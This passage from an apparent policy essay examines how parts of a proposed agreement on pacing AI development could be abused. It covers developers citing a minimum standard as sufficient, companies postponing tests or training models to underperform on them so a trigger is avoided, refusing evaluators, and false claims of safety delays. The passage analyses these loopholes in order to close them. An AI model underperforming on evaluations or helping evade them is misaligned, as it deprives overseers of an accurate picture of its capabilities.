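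Each part could be abused. Developers could cite the floor as evidence that they had done enough, as some of Trump's advisers have done with the accord. If the floor were a condition for entering the full agreement rather than an alternative to it, developers could still do this, but the evaluators would stay in place for a second attempt.

A company could avoid the trigger by postponing a test or training its model to do badly on it. Evaluators therefore need to choose the tests and see how the company trains its models. A single company could also block the long wait by refusing to admit evaluators, so the law would have to require companies to admit them.

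The exit is the easiest part to misuse. The evaluators' confirmation guards against false claims about American companies, but for foreign companies the government would have to rely on intelligence, and the government may have its own reasons to want a faster pace. The design limits the damage by returning developers to the 14-day wait rather than to no wait. Because a developer keeps whatever it builds during the exit, the terms could also limit it to catching up with the company that cheated, although an evaluator would find it hard to tell exactly when the two companies' models were equally capable.

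Compensation could reward delays that would have happened anyway. A developer whose chips arrived late could describe the delay as a safety measure and claim the credit and the money. To prevent this, evaluators would have to certify that the developer was ready to start training when it chose to wait.
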